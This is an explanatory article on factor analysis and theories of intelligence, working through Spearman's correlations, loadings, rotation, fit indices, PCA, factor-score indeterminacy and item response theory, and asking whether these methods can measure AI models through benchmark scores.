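# Factor analysis, theories of intelligence, and whether they can measure AI systems

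## What pattern in test scores led psychologists to look for hidden abilities?

Factor analysis is a statistical method for inferring a small number of hidden quantities from a larger number of measured ones. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study intelligence. They gave many people several mental tests, noticed that people who did well on one tended to do well on the others, and asked what hidden abilities could produce that pattern. Much of the standard theory of human intelligence came out of this work, including the idea of a single general ability, called *g*. Since 2023 researchers have applied the same method to AI, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring models) as a test.

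### Scores, variance and correlation

A test score is a number that summarises how a test-taker, either a person or an AI model, did on a set of tasks, such as marks out of 100, questions right, or seconds needed. One score means little alone, since 70 in French might be good or bad depending on how everyone else did on the same paper. Factor analysis therefore starts with a table of scores for many test-takers on several tests. The invented table below is small enough to work through by hand.

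| Pupil | French | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 40 | 65 |
| Ben | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Chloe | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| Dan | 70 | 50 | 85 |
| Eva | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| *Average* | *60* | *50* | *65* |

Variance measures how widely the scores in one column spread around their average. The average French mark is 60, so the marks deviate from it by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. The variance is the average of the squares of these deviations, which are squared so that the negative ones don't cancel the positive ones: (400 + 100 + 0 + 100 + 400) / 5 = 200. Mathematics and music also have a variance of 200, even though their averages differ.

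Correlation measures how far two columns vary in step. Take each pupil's deviation in French and multiply it by the same pupil's deviation in mathematics. A pupil who is above average in both subjects, or below average in both, adds a positive number; a pupil who is above in one and below in the other adds a negative number. Then add up the products and divide by the largest total that the two spreads would allow:

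r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

Here x is a pupil's deviation in one subject, y is the same pupil's deviation in the other, and Σ means "add up over all pupils". For French and mathematics the products are 200, 200, 0, 0 and 400, which add up to 800. The bottom of the fraction is √(1000 × 1000) = 1000, so r = 0.8. r ranges from −1 (the columns move in exactly opposite directions) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (the columns move exactly together). French and music correlate at 0.6, and mathematics and music at 0.5.

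A correlation describes a tendency, and individuals can depart from it. Dan, for example, is the best musician of the five but only average at mathematics. Still, all three correlations in the table are positive, and they did not have to be. At another school, students who spent more time on piano might spend less on algebra, so the better musicians would tend to be worse at mathematics.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

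Around 1900, it was unclear whether real scores would look like the invented ones. Clark Wissler had compared Columbia University students' results on laboratory tests with their course standing and found an average correlation of only 0.06. The English psychologist Charles Spearman thought that poor methods had hidden the pattern. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he complained that the Columbia experimenters had examined students three at a time on twenty-two tests and had also recorded the shape of each student's nose, ears and forehead, all within forty-five minutes.

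Spearman's own experiments were small but more careful. One group was the twenty-four oldest children of a village school in Berkshire. He tested each child separately, measuring the smallest difference in pitch, brightness and weight the child could detect. For intelligence, he used three rankings based on other people's judgement. One ranked the children by cleverness in school, and the other two, which he got from the two oldest children, ranked them by "common sense" out of school. All nine correlations between a sense and a ranking were positive, ranging from 0.25 to 0.47.

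The more famous result comes from a preparatory school for well-off boys. Spearman tested thirty-three of them on pitch and obtained their examination ranks in classics, French, English and mathematics. ("English" meant all the lessons that the school taught in English, such as history, geography and Scripture.) Older boys stood higher in the school simply because they were older, so he replaced each boy's school rank with the difference between that rank and the boy's rank in age. Music lessons sharpen the ear, so he also set aside the eleven boys who took none. That left twenty-two, for whom he had a ranking in music as well. These are the correlations:

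| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All the correlations are positive. The languages correlate strongly with each other, as we would expect if shared content were the whole explanation. But musical talent correlates more strongly with classics (0.63) than with telling two tones apart (0.40), even though the latter is also a musical skill.

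The correlations also show a second pattern, which Spearman called a hierarchy. Each of the other measures correlates most strongly with classics, usually followed by French, and the correlations shrink steadily towards the bottom right of the table. The only exception is that mathematics correlates slightly more with music than with pitch. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if all six measures depended on the same thing to different degrees.

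Spearman proposed that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that each activity also draws on something specific to itself. He put the ratio of common to specific at 99 to 1 for classics, close to even for music, and 19 to 81 for judging weights. Wilhelm and Schroeders's *Accepted Views on the Structure of Intelligence* gives the modern textbook version, in which one general factor accounts for the correlations between all the tests, people also differ in ways specific to each test, and whatever remains is measurement error. So Eva's 75 in music reflects her general ability, her particular gift for music and her luck on the day. Of these, only general ability also affects her French mark, which is why marks in the two subjects tend to rise and fall together.

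Spearman argued that correlations this large would almost never arise by chance, even in a group of only twenty-two boys. That is a fair point, but his other data were messier. Among the younger village children, the raw correlation between hearing and intelligence was −0.25, and it became positive (0.41) only after he corrected for age and measurement error. At the preparatory school, the tests of brightness and weight correlated with school standing at only 0.13 and 0.12. Spearman blamed the conditions, since the boys had passed the weights and cards around the room, mostly with no master present. His explanations are plausible, but the tidy table still comes from the most favourable of his school experiments.

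His boldest claim deserves more suspicion. After correcting for measurement error, he concluded that whatever the sensory tests had in common was identical to whatever the school subjects had in common, with a correlation of 1.00. For the preparatory school, he averaged the results of two correction formulas, 1.04 and 0.96, even though a true correlation cannot exceed 1.

### The positive manifold and latent variables

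The basic pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, is that all the tests in a battery (the set of tests that a researcher analyses together) correlate positively with one another. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, researchers have replicated it many times across contexts, cultures and populations. Modern samples can be much larger than Spearman's. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used cognitive data from 27,100 participants in a large British health study, and the correlations between its four tests ranged from 0.30 to 0.41 in size. These are weaker than most of Spearman's correlations, perhaps partly because four of his six measures were subjects that the same boys had studied and sat examinations for in the same school.

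To explain the pattern, psychologists turned to latent variables, which are quantities that researchers don't observe directly but infer from things they can observe, such as scores. A factor is a latent variable that accounts for the correlations among several tests. Spearman gave the example of two people whose fortunes rise and fall together, perhaps because both own shares in the same stock. An observer could infer the stock from their bank balances alone.

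Psychologists also infer hidden attributes when they study traits other than intelligence. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes this as the routine way of thinking in much of the psychology of individual differences, where researchers explain positive correlations by an underlying attribute such as depression, extraversion or leadership. But correlations can have other causes. Two people's fortunes might rise and fall together because they trade with each other, for example. Spearman allowed that a correlation might come from a complicated interaction of forces, and he declined to say what his general function was in psychological terms. More than a century later, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes *g* as a universal statistical finding but calls the cause of the correlations a mystery.

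### Why an ability that everyone shares leaves no trace

Everything so far concerns differences between test-takers. Suppose the teacher adds a fourth test to the invented table and asks each pupil to name the colours of ten crayons. All five get ten out of ten. Every deviation from the mean is zero, so the variance is zero and the correlation with French is 0/0, which is undefined. Naming colours takes sight, memory and language, but a factor analyst would still have to drop the column because the pupils don't differ in their ability to do it.

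The evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa treated *g* as an information-processing mechanism that all humans possess. In *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, Borsboom and Dolan (2006) replied that the evidence for *g* is the positive manifold, which concerns how people differ. A later comment on Kanazawa's work, *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggested*, contrasts *g* with language acquisition and colour perception, which are human universals. Factor analysis of adults' test scores could therefore entirely miss a capacity as remarkable as learning a language.

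A correlation depends on who takes the tests as well as on what the tests measure, and it tends to shrink when the test-takers are more alike in ability. If we keep only the three best French pupils from the invented table (Chloe, Dan and Eva), the correlation between French and mathematics falls from 0.8 to 0.5, though nobody's marks have changed. Spearman used the same point against the Columbia results, arguing that university students are a selection of the most able, so they differ less from one another and their correlations shrink.

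A pattern found across a group also may not hold within any one member of it. Virtually all the evidence on the structure of intelligence comes from comparing people with one another, according to *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures of cognitive abilities*, and many of the things that make people differ, such as schooling, vary less, or differently, within one person from day to day. If people who are good at French also tend to be good at mathematics, it doesn't follow that Eva's mathematics improves on days when her French does.

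### Two traditions, and a new kind of test-taker

*Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023), a survey of research on machines that act intelligently as a group, divides theories of intelligence into two main traditions. The psychometric tradition, which descends from Spearman, tries to identify and count the basic abilities by studying correlations between test scores. The developmental or holistic tradition starts from the intellect that a person acquires.

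AI researchers have borrowed from the psychometric tradition, starting with its tests. In the 2000s, a programme called "Psychometric AI" set out to build systems that could do well on all established tests of intelligence and mental ability. *AI Evaluation* (2014) recounts how Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, then proposed giving IQ tests to Watson, the IBM system that had beaten human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and offered to have a special set of tests drawn up.

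More recently, researchers have borrowed the statistics. The formula for correlation doesn't require the rows of the table to be people. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* reports evidence of a general factor in the scores of twenty-two cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, on eleven cognitive tasks, although some of the tasks measured the animals rather unreliably. The rows can also be AI models, and the columns benchmarks for coding, mathematics, reading comprehension and so on. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others, the table has a positive manifold, and a factor analyst can extract a general factor from it just as from schoolboys' marks.

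In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) points out that designers of human tests make assumptions about test-takers that are hard to enforce for machines. A machine may have fast reactions that have nothing to do with intelligence, for example, and a fair test for both humans and machines could not require knowledge that only humans acquire. A boy who comes top in Latin has almost certainly learned some Latin, but the training data of a model that comes top on a benchmark may have included the questions and answers.

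*Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* suggests that the choice of factor model should depend on the nature of the entity being tested. Psychologists' factor models all came from tests on people, and AI systems have very different strengths and weaknesses. Factor analysis will return a factor whether or not those models describe AI systems, so it is an open question whether they do, or whether a factor that looks like Spearman's has a different origin in machines.

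## How does factor analysis turn test scores into estimates of hidden abilities?

Spearman thought that each score mixes an ability common to all the tests with something peculiar to one of them. Modern researchers allow for several common abilities and write the idea as an equation:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one test-taker's scores on every test in the battery, and f is the list of that person's standings on the hidden factors (there may be only one). L is a table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. A loading measures how strongly a test's score depends on a factor. The list e contains the part of each score that the factors don't explain, which comes from skills that only that test needs and from luck. Researchers usually standardise the scores first, rescaling each test's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they put the factors on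 the same scale.

The data contain only the test scores, x. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) describes the model as a regression whose explanatory variables nobody can observe directly. To make the model usable, researchers assume that the parts of the scores the factors don't explain are unrelated to the factors and to one another, so two tests can correlate only through the factors.

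With one factor, the model's predictions are easy to work out. A test-taker scores l₁f + e₁ on test 1 and l₂f + e₂ on test 2, where l₁ and l₂ are the loadings. The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product over all test-takers. Multiplying out gives four terms. Three of them contain a leftover and average to zero, and the fourth, l₁l₂f², averages to l₁l₂ because f has a variance of 1. So the correlation is just the product of the loadings:

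r₁₂ = l₁ × l₂

With several factors, the same reasoning gives R = LΦL′ + Ψ. R is the table of correlations between tests, Φ is the table of correlations between factors, L′ is L with its rows and columns swapped, and Ψ has the variances of the leftovers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

### A worked example with one factor

Suppose that four tests load on a single factor at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying the loadings in pairs gives six correlations:

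| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | 0.56 | | |
| Test 3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Test 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that comes from the factor, which psychologists call the communality. It is 0.64 for test 1 but only 0.25 for test 4, so three quarters of the variance in test 4 comes from sources other than the factor.

A researcher sees only the six correlations and has to work backwards. To check whether one factor is enough, split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the two correlations. There are three ways to do this:

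- 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products are equal because each contains all four loadings exactly once. Psychologists call the difference between two such products a tetrad difference. When a single factor accounts for all the correlations, every tetrad difference is zero.

The loadings themselves come from a similar trick. The product r₁₂ × r₁₃ contains l₁ twice and l₂ and l₃ once each, so dividing by r₂₃ leaves l₁²:

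0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, the loading that we started with. (−0.8 would work just as well if all the other signs flipped too, so the direction of a factor is a convention.)

The correlations from Spearman's twenty-two boys nearly pass this check. For classics, French, English and mathematics, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, and with so few boys, chance could easily explain the differences. The invented marks in French, mathematics and music can't test the model this way. Their three correlations give loadings of 0.98, 0.82 and 0.61, which reproduce the correlations exactly, but three loadings can usually be found to fit three correlations, whatever caused them. With four tests, four loadings have to fit six correlations, so the model may not fit.

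### Choosing the number of factors

Real correlations never match a one-factor pattern exactly, partly because of sampling error and partly because the tests may share more than one thing, so the researcher has to decide how many factors to look for. *The comparison data forest* describes this as seemingly the hardest decision in the procedure, because using too few factors may miss a distinct ability, while using too many splits a single ability into several poorly defined factors.

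Most of the rules rely on eigenvalues. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance across test-takers that a weighted sum of the test scores can have when the squares of the weights add up to 1. The second is the largest variance of another such sum that is uncorrelated with the first sum, and so on until there are as many eigenvalues as tests. If the tests were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1. In the four-test example, they are 2.27, 0.72, 0.59 and 0.43.

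Under Kaiser's rule, researchers keep as many factors as there are eigenvalues above 1, reasoning that a factor should explain at least as much variance as a single test. In the scree test, they plot the eigenvalues in order and look for where the curve bends and flattens out. Kaiser's rule gives the right number of factors for the four tests because those correlations are exact. In a real sample, chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even when the tests share no underlying factor, and researchers using the scree test can disagree about where the curve bends.

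John Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, deals with the chance correlations directly:

1. Generate many sets of random numbers (100, say) with as many test-takers and tests as the real data but no factors.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of each random set.
3. Compare the first real eigenvalue with the first random ones, the second with the second, and so on.
4. Keep factors for as long as the real eigenvalue is larger than its random counterparts.

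Horn compared each eigenvalue with the average of the random ones, but many researchers now use the 95th percentile, which is stricter. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Chinese Version of the Digital Self-Efficacy Scale*, for example, the first four eigenvalues of a student questionnaire were 14.97, 1.51, 0.57 and 0.36, against random thresholds of 0.40, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.23. The fifth was 0.15, below its threshold of 0.20, so the analysis supported four factors. (The thresholds are below 1 because this version of the method excludes variance that belongs to single items.) But a factor that is distinguishable from noise isn't necessarily important. The fourth eigenvalue here is about a fortieth of the first.

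Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, tested such rules on simulated data with a known number of main factors. Each dataset had twenty variables and three main factors, plus 200 minor ones to imitate the messiness of real data. Kaiser's rule gave the right number of main factors at most 12% of the time. Parallel analysis gave the right number 90–98% of the time when the main factors accounted for 60–80% of each variable's variance, but only 2–11% of the time when they accounted for 20–40%.

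When parallel analysis failed, it mostly found too many factors, as it did in the earlier simulations that *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) reviews. In the weak-factor condition, it did slightly worse with 1,000 test-takers than with 100, probably because a larger sample lets it detect some of the minor factors, which are present in the simulated data but counted as errors. The "number of factors" therefore depends partly on which influences the researcher considers small enough to ignore. This doesn't explain the errors of Kaiser's rule, yet 55% of studies still use it, according to one survey that Cosemans and colleagues cite.

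### Extraction and rotation

Once researchers have chosen the number of factors, they estimate the loadings, a step called extraction. In one common method, principal axis factoring, they guess each test's communality and put the guesses on the diagonal of the correlation table in place of the 1s. They then calculate the loadings that best reproduce this altered table, square them to get better guesses, and repeat until the loadings barely change. In the four-test example, this gives loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

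With two or more factors, however, the correlations don't determine the loadings. Suppose that tests A and B use words, tests C and D use shapes, and an extraction gives the loadings on the left of this table:

| Test | General ability | Contrast | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| D | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

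When factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. A and B therefore correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, as do C and D. Any test from one pair correlates with any test from the other at 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.20. A psychologist could naturally interpret these loadings to mean that everyone has some amount of general ability and also leans towards words or shapes.

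We can treat each test's two loadings as coordinates on graph paper and turn the axes by 45 degrees. The points stay where they are, but their coordinates change. Test A's become (0.6 + 0.4)/√2 = 0.71 and (0.6 − 0.4)/√2 = 0.14, and the right-hand side of the table shows the rest. Apart from rounding, the correlations are the same as before: 0.71² + 0.14² = 0.52 within a pair, and 2 × 0.71 × 0.14 = 0.20 across pairs. But the factors now represent two separate abilities, one mostly for words and one mostly for shapes, and no general ability.

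Testing more people wouldn't show which of these explanations is right, because they predict the same correlations. Every rotation between them also fits equally well. Researchers therefore need another criterion, and the most popular comes from the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued for several distinct abilities. He recommended "simple structure", in which each test loads heavily on few factors and hardly at all on the others. Varimax, a standard procedure, finds the rotation that comes closest to this while keeping the factors uncorrelated. Here it would choose the loadings on the right-hand side of the table. Oblique rotations allow the factors to correlate.

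Simple structure makes factors easier to name, and it's reasonable to hope that a vocabulary test doesn't depend on every ability a person has. But simple structure is a preference about what explanations should look like. If a general ability affected every test, a procedure that looks for loadings near zero would tend to hide it.

### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

The methods described so far are exploratory factor analysis, in which any test may load on any factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies a structure in advance, usually by fixing many of the loadings at zero. For example, she might specify that A and B load only on a verbal factor, that C and D load only on a spatial one, and that the two factors may correlate. The factors can then no longer be rotated, because rotation would make some of the zero loadings nonzero. Fixing these loadings also leaves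 fewer unknowns than correlations, so the proposed structure can fail to fit the data.

To measure how badly the data contradict a model, researchers start from chi-square (χ²), a number that grows with the gap between the predicted correlations and the observed ones. If the model is right, χ² should on average equal the degrees of freedom (df), which here means the number of correlations minus the number of loadings and factor correlations that the researcher has to estimate. Any excess counts as misfit. The two most common indices scale the excess in different ways:

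RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of test-takers, and the subscript 0 marks a "null" model in which no two tests correlate. The RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) is the misfit per degree of freedom, corrected for sample size, so lower is better. The CFI (comparative fit index) is the share of the null model's misfit that the researcher's model removes, so higher is better.

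Suppose 501 people take twelve tests, and the model has three correlated factors with four tests each. The tests have 66 correlations between them, and the model has 12 loadings and 3 factor correlations, which leaves 51 degrees of freedom. If χ² is 102, the RMSEA is √[51 / (51 × 500)] = 0.045. If χ²₀ is 1,086 with 66 degrees of freedom, the CFI is 1 − 51/1,020 = 0.95.

This fit only just counts as good by the usual standards, which are a CFI of at least 0.95, an RMSEA of at most 0.06, and an SRMR (roughly, the average gap between predicted and observed correlations) of at most 0.08. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* repeats older, looser guidelines for the RMSEA: below 0.05 is a close fit, 0.05 to 0.08 is reasonable, and above 0.10 is unacceptable.

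These cutoffs are less well supported than their popularity suggests. They come from a simulation study by Hu and Bentler, which had been cited over 95,000 times according to *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* (Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner, 2023). Every dataset in the study had three factors and fifteen items, and Hu and Bentler themselves warned against generalising from it.

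The indices also depend on things other than whether the model is right. If the twelve tests in the example above had correlated more weakly, so that χ²₀ was only 576, the model's own misfit would be the same, but the CFI would drop to 1 − 51/510 = 0.90 and the model would fail. In earlier simulations that Groskurth and colleagues review, the RMSEA made wrong models look worse when the tests had high loadings, so a wrong model is more likely to pass with poor tests than with good ones.

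Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025), in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, recommend that researchers work out their own cutoffs. To do this, researchers simulate data that resemble their own, once with the model true and once with a specific alternative true, and see which index and threshold best distinguish the two cases. This seems clearly better than borrowing cutoffs derived from fifteen-item questionnaires, but researchers still have to decide which alternatives are worth ruling out.

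### One factor, correlated factors, a hierarchy or a bifactor model

Confirmatory studies of intelligence mostly compare four structures. We can illustrate all four with the small words-and-shapes example, where the correlations were 0.52 within a pair and 0.20 across pairs.

| Model | Hidden quantities | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | *g* only | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Correlated factors | A verbal and a spatial factor, correlating at 0.38 | 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52 | 0.72 × 0.38 × 0.72 = 0.20 |
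| Hierarchical | *g* affects the verbal and spatial factors, which affect the tests | 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52 | 0.72 × 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.72 = 0.20 |
| Bifactor | *g* affects every test directly, beside separate verbal and spatial factors | 0.45² + 0.57² = 0.52 | 0.45² = 0.20 |

A single factor with equal loadings predicts the same correlation for every pair of tests, and the best-fitting value is 0.31. A single factor with unequal loadings doesn't fit either, because it requires the tetrad products to be equal, and they are 0.27 and 0.04. The other three models fit perfectly, apart from rounding.

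However, they mean different things. In the correlated-factors model, verbal and spatial ability are correlated, but the model doesn't explain why. In the hierarchical model (also called higher-order), they are correlated because both depend on *g*, which has no direct effect on any test. In the bifactor model, *g* affects each test directly, and the verbal factor is whatever A and B share beyond *g*. A person with a high verbal factor in the bifactor model is better with words than her general ability would suggest, but she may still be worse with words than most people.

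With more tests, the hierarchical and bifactor models can make different predictions. Suppose the verbal factor loads 0.8 on *g* and 0.6 on a part independent of *g* (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). A vocabulary test that loads 0.9 on the verbal factor then loads 0.72 on *g* and 0.54 on the independent part. A spelling test that loads 0.5 on the verbal factor loads 0.40 and 0.30. The ratio is 4 to 3 for both tests, and a hierarchical model requires it to be the same for every test under the same factor. A bifactor model lets the ratio vary from test to test, so the hierarchical model is a special case of it.

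*The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (Cucina and Byle, 2017) compared the two models on 58 datasets from 31 test batteries, with 1.7 million test-takers in all. The bifactor model fitted better in more than 90% of 166 comparisons. The median gain in CFI was 0.076 and the median RMSEA fell by 0.028, which are big differences by the usual cutoffs.

But the bifactor model is more flexible, which gives it an unfair advantage. In a simulation that Cucina and Byle discuss, the fit indices favoured it 64–83% of the time even though the hierarchical model was true. They reply that the bifactor model fitted better in 90% of the comparisons they examined, which is more than a bias of that size would produce. This argument is weakened because many of the 166 comparisons are repeated analyses of the same datasets, so they are not independent. Real tests also overlap in small ways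 that neither model includes, and other simulations have found that this can also favour the bifactor model. But one study allowed for such overlaps and still found that the bifactor model fitted better.

In *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) take the poor fit as a reason to reject the hierarchical model, but not as a reason to believe in the bifactor model. They argue that when the proportions are free to vary, it becomes unclear what the narrower factors are. They add that abilities which directly influence one another could produce the same pattern of fit. Logically, this seems right to me, because a model can fit better than a rival and still be false.

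*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same four structures, and two variants, to language models' answers to benchmark questions. It used a factor for each benchmark, where psychologists would use factors for abilities such as verbal or spatial ability.

### How principal component analysis differs

Some studies of AI models use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. PCA works from the same correlation table but keeps the 1s on the diagonal, so it summarises all the variance in the scores, including luck and skills specific to one test. Each component is a weighted sum of the scores, unlike a factor, which researchers assume underlies the scores. The variance of each component is one of the table's eigenvalues.

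In the four-test example, the true loadings were 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, but the first principal component has loadings of 0.83, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.65. PCA overstates all four, and the weakest test's loading the most. If these were factor loadings, tests 3 and 4 would correlate at nearly 0.5, but they actually correlate at 0.30. The component also accounts for 57% of the total variance, while the factor that generated the scores accounts for only 43.5%. The reported "variance explained" by a general factor therefore depends on the method used.

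The gap between PCA and factor analysis narrows as the number of tests grows, because the diagonal makes up a smaller share of the table. It holds 4 of the 16 entries with four tests, but only 100 of the 10,000 with a hundred tests. AI studies that use only a handful of benchmarks benefit little from this. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the "capabilities" PCA extracts from AI scores are too closely fitted to the particular benchmarks used, because PCA ignores measurement error.

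PCA also appears to avoid the problem of rotation. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) points out that PCA loadings are unique except for their signs, because after any rotation the components would no longer each have the greatest possible variance. For the words-and-shapes tests, PCA gives a first component on which all four tests load equally and a second that contrasts the two pairs. This matches the "general ability" interpretation, but only because PCA takes the direction of greatest variance first. Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, every test loads positively on the first component, so finding such a component adds nothing to the discovery that the correlations are positive.

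### Why factor scores are not unique

Loadings describe tests, but people often want to know about the test-takers, such as how much of the hidden ability Eva has, or which of two AI models has more of it. Estimates of a test-taker's standing on a factor are called factor scores, and they have a problem that remains even if we know the loadings perfectly.

In the four-test example, suppose a test-taker scores exactly 1 (one standard deviation above average) on every test. Her ability might be 1, with leftovers of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, or it might be 0.5, with leftovers of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. Both combinations produce her scores. There are five unknowns (her ability and the four leftovers) but only four scores, so infinitely many answers are possible.

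They are not all equally likely. The best estimate, which weights each test by its loading divided by its leftover variance, puts her at 1.12. Across all test-takers, such estimates correlate with the factor at 0.89. *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* gives a formula that splits a factor score into a part that the test scores determine and an arbitrary part. A statistician can change the arbitrary part to construct many different sets of factor scores that all satisfy the model exactly. The lowest possible correlation between two such sets is 2 × 0.89² − 1, or about 0.57. So two researchers with the same tests, people and loadings could rank those people quite differently, and both rankings would fit the model equally well.

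The American statistician Edwin Wilson raised this objection to Spearman's *g* in the 1920s, and it persists today. Some statisticians, following David Bartholomew, see it as only ordinary uncertainty. On this view, which *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* adopts, the model includes a probability distribution for the factor. Each test-taker then has a definite expected score with a margin of error, and the indeterminacy disappears. Peeters replies that this only redescribes the same problem. I don't think the dispute matters much for ranking test-takers, because both sides agree that four tests leave a lot of room for error.

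They also agree that more tests reduce the indeterminacy. With forty tests instead of four, ten at each of the four loadings, the estimates would correlate with the factor at 0.99, and any two valid sets of factor scores would correlate at 0.95 or more. Peeters proves that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit, and suggests that the factor model might suit very large sets of measurements better than the questionnaires psychologists traditionally use.

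Estimates of narrow factors are less accurate than estimates of general ones. In *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, a study of mental disorders, estimates of the general factor correlated with the factor itself at 0.83–0.89, compared with 0.65–0.80 for the narrower factors in the bifactor models. At a correlation of 0.65, two equally valid sets of scores for the same factor could have a slightly negative correlation with each other.

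*Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement* notes that different ways of estimating factor scores give different results, and that loadings vary from sample to sample. Estimated factor scores also average zero in whatever sample they come from. A score of zero therefore means "average for this group", and the same test-taker would get a lower score in a stronger group.

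### From whole tests to single questions

Factor analysis usually starts from total scores. For single questions, which a test-taker gets either right or wrong, a straight-line equation is awkward, since it can predict less than 0% or more than 100% success. Item response theory (IRT) replaces the line with an S-shaped curve. In its three-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

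P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the test-taker's ability and plays the part of f. The other three letters describe the question, or item:

- b is its difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its floor and 1.
- a is its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises around that point.
- c is the guessing parameter, the chance that someone with very little ability gets the item right anyway.

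Suppose a question has four options, so c = 0.25, with b = 1 and a = 1.5. A test-taker of average ability (θ = 0) has a 39% chance of answering correctly. At θ = 1 the chance is 62.5%, and at θ = 2 it is 86%. If the question had a lower discrimination (a), these three chances would be closer together. If nobody can guess the answer, c is 0, and the formula reduces to the two-parameter version.

IRT is closely related to the factor model, as Hardy and colleagues explain. Suppose each test-taker has a hidden continuous score on an item, equal to a loading times ability plus a leftover, and answers correctly whenever this score passes a threshold. If the leftovers follow a bell curve, the chance of success is an S-shaped function of ability that is almost the same as the logistic curve without guessing. A higher loading makes the curve steeper, so an item's discrimination plays much the same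 role as a test's loading. The item's difficulty is the threshold divided by the loading.

Researchers can also run a factor analysis on right-or-wrong answers by estimating how strongly the hidden continuous scores behind them correlate (the tetrachoric correlation) and analysing those correlations instead of the ordinary ones. The theory favours this method, but it made the number of factors harder to find in simulations by Cosemans and colleagues. In one condition with strong, uncorrelated factors, 1,000 test-takers and items that half of them got right, parallel analysis found the correct number of factors 96% of the time with ordinary correlations and 71% with tetrachoric ones.

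IRT is useful in practice because it separates the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the test-takers. If two people answer different questions, researchers who already know the parameters of those questions can estimate both abilities on the same scale. This is much harder with total scores, because 15 out of 20 on an easy paper may indicate less ability than 10 out of 20 on a hard one. But researchers usually still set the zero and the unit of the scale using a group of test-takers. A question with b = 1 suits someone one standard deviation above that group's average, but the number alone doesn't describe what the question requires anyone to do.

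## What abilities has factor analysis found in people?

Psychologists soon found that similar tests often correlated more strongly than Spearman's one-factor model could explain. Cyril Burt, another English psychologist, collected data in which the tetrad differences were clearly not zero. Spearman at first replied that such tests were too alike to count as separate, but by 1927 he had reluctantly accepted "group factors", which affect several tests but not all of them. Psychologists have argued ever since about how many group factors there are, and whether there is a general factor above them.

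### Thurstone's primary mental abilities

Thurstone, the American who recommended simple structure, recalls in his autobiographical essay *L. L. Thurstone* that psychologists had spent a quarter of a century debating whether correlations supported one general factor. He asked instead how many factors the correlations required, and used the data to determine whether any of them was general. He started by noticing that a tetrad difference is the determinant of a two-by-two block of the correlation table. If all of these determinants are zero, one factor is enough. If some are not zero but all the three-by-three determinants are, two factors are enough, and so on.

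In the spring of 1934, Thurstone gave fifty-seven tests to 240 volunteers. He published the full analysis in 1938 and became known for a list of seven "primary mental abilities" that did not include *g*. The seven were verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

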